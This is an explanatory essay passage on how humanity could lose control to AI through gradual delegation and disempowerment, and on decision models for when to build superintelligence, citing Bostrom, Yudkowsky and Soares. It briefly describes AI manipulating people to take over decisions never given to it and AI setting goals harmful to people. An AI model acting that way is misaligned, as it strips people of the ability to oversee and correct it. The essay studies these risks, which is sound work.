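The right to reverse a decision is worth little if reversing it costs too much. Suppose a city lets an AI system plan its buses. In the first year, going back to human planners would cost £1 million, so the council would do it if the system were causing more harm than that. Ten years later, the planners have retired, the city has built its depots around the system's timetables, and going back would cost £20 million. The council has the same legal right, but it would now tolerate twenty times as much harm before using it. It could keep the cost down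 by employing a few planners and having them run the buses for a week each year, though passengers might wait longer that week.

### Losing control one decision at a time

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes how the same thing could happen to humanity as a whole. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people hand it most of the decisions that require competence. AI may also use manipulation to take over decisions that nobody meant to give it. Once it makes most decisions, people no longer control the future, which turns out badly by human standards.

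AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that is much better than they are, even when it makes many "decisions" for them. A driver who lets a navigation app choose the route still chooses where to go. Similarly, the owner of a company can control it while making hardly any of its decisions, as long as she can tell how well her managers are doing and dismiss the bad ones.

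Ajeya Cotra, a researcher quoted by AI Impacts, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to help. Many people apply because the prize is so large, and the child can't tell an honest candidate from one who is just good at interviews. People choosing between superintelligent systems might be in the same position. The navigation app is a poor comparison here, because a driver can easily see whether it has led to the right address.

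Each handover could also make sense for the organisation involved while all of them together leave everyone worse off, as with carbon emissions. Suppose 1,000 organisations can each gain 10 by handing their decisions to AI, but each handover weakens people's shared ability to correct mistakes, so every organisation loses 0.02. An organisation gains 9.98 from its own handover. If all 1,000 hand over their decisions, each gains 10 but loses 20.

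In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A state that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and content. Citizens might still have the legal right to take decisions back from machines, but they would have less power to insist on it. Pensioners keep a lot of influence by voting, even though they no longer work. However, votes have force only if officials, courts and police respect the result, and AI could take over much of their work too.

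De Villiers-Botha, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, adds that a system able to solve problems people can't solve would need the freedom to set its own goals, and might choose goals that are bad for people. AI's recent mathematical proofs count against the strongest version of this claim, because AI solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations without having to decide which theorems were worth proving. The claim is more plausible for a system in charge of ending poverty, which would have to choose many smaller goals along the way.

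Some politicians want to prevent humans from losing control of AI. On November 30, 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon start improving itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The effect of such an agreement would depend largely on how it defined "control". If control means that people must be able to switch a system off, they could still delegate almost everything to it, and after ten years they might find, like the city with its buses, that they could no longer manage without it.

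For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. The questions were about AI in general, so the results don't show how people would feel about a machine setting their taxes. But distrust evidently doesn't stop people from using AI, so they might hand over many decisions without ever consenting the way a patient consents to surgery.

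### Building now or waiting

Before people can use a superintelligence, or hand any decisions to it, somebody has to build it, and that could itself be a catastrophe. Score success as 1 and catastrophe as 0, and suppose that building now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Waiting for more safety research would cost 10% of the benefit, because some people would die before they could enjoy it:

| Choice | Risk of catastrophe | Value of success | Average value |
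|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20% | 1 | 0.80 |
| Wait, and safety improves a lot | 5% | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Wait, and safety improves a little | 15% | 0.9 | 0.765 |

Waiting is the better choice only if it cuts the risk below about 11%. If it could cut the risk to either 5% or 15%, and nobody knows which, waiting is better as long as the cut to 5% has at least a 39% chance.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) looks at this choice from the point of view of people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery. He prefers this to some critics' comparison with Russian roulette, which he thinks ignores the roughly 170,000 people who already die every day.

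He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which implies about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

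The limit is this high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, launching would increase life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%. The limit also falls if people care less about the distant future. In his later models, Bostrom often discounts future years by 3% a year, so that a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as this year. Applying that discount to the simple choice, with constant death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year, gives a limit of 1 − (1/1,400 + 0.03) / (1/40 + 0.03), or about 44%. A patient might reasonably accept surgery with a 44% risk of death, but the argument no longer justifies taking almost any risk, however large.

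Bostrom's other models allow for delay. The best delay is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. Unless the starting risk is very high, the best delay is usually less than ten years. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, because researchers can learn more from the real system than from its predecessors. He also models safety tests and concludes that developers should launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, although the tests he imagines can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

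These models probably overstate the harm of a short delay. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which fits an average of 40 years left only if the risk of death doesn't rise with age. At that rate, almost 10% of people now alive would die during a four-year delay, about the same as the loss from waiting in the table. But 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are too young to be likely to die soon. At this lower rate, about 3% would die in four years. Waiting would then be worth about 0.97 × 0.85 = 0.82 even if the risk fell only to 15%, so it would be better than building now.

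That 3% would be mostly old or seriously ill people, who would lose their whole chance of a longer life. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict here, because the old, sick and poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

An even longer wait would make sense for people not yet born, since they would lose almost nothing from a few years' delay and a catastrophe would prevent them from existing. If waiting lost only 0.1% of the benefit, it would be worth 0.999 × 0.85, or about 0.85, even with the smaller improvement in safety. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He leaves those generations out of his new calculations, and he warns in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a final judgement would have to include important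 factors the paper doesn't cover.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the choice between building now and never building a false one. They want people to build superintelligence eventually, but they think that rushing would almost certainly kill everyone, including the sick people it was supposed to save. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is about the size of the risk. If the risk were 99% today, building now would be worth only 0.01 of the full benefit, a bad choice even by Bostrom's simplest calculation. If waiting lost half the benefit but cut the risk to 20%, it would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

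Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that sick people have better options, such as gene therapy, cancer vaccines, medical research with narrower AI, and preserving their brains until doctors can revive them. Brain preservation is very speculative, since nobody has ever revived a preserved brain. But better ordinary medicine would make waiting for safer AI less harmful, and Bostrom agrees. He calculates that if people knew medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years would carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

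Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody has asked the sick and dying, or their families, whether they want to gamble with the families' lives. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's comparison with surgery, because a heart patient agrees to risk one life, while a company that launched a superintelligence would risk everyone's, mostly without their agreement. Even if 0.80 were the best available score, the company would still need to answer Estlund's question about what makes it the boss. The Statement on Superintelligence demands strong public support, which is at least a possible source of an answer.

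Waiting is useful only if people use the time to reduce the risk. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example if careful companies stopped work while careless ones continued. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power that AI will soon give us. Four years might be enough for researchers to develop much better safety tests. But if no government or company were willing to cancel a launch after a failed test, the risk might still be close to 20%, and everyone who died in the meantime would have lost their chance to benefit for nothing.
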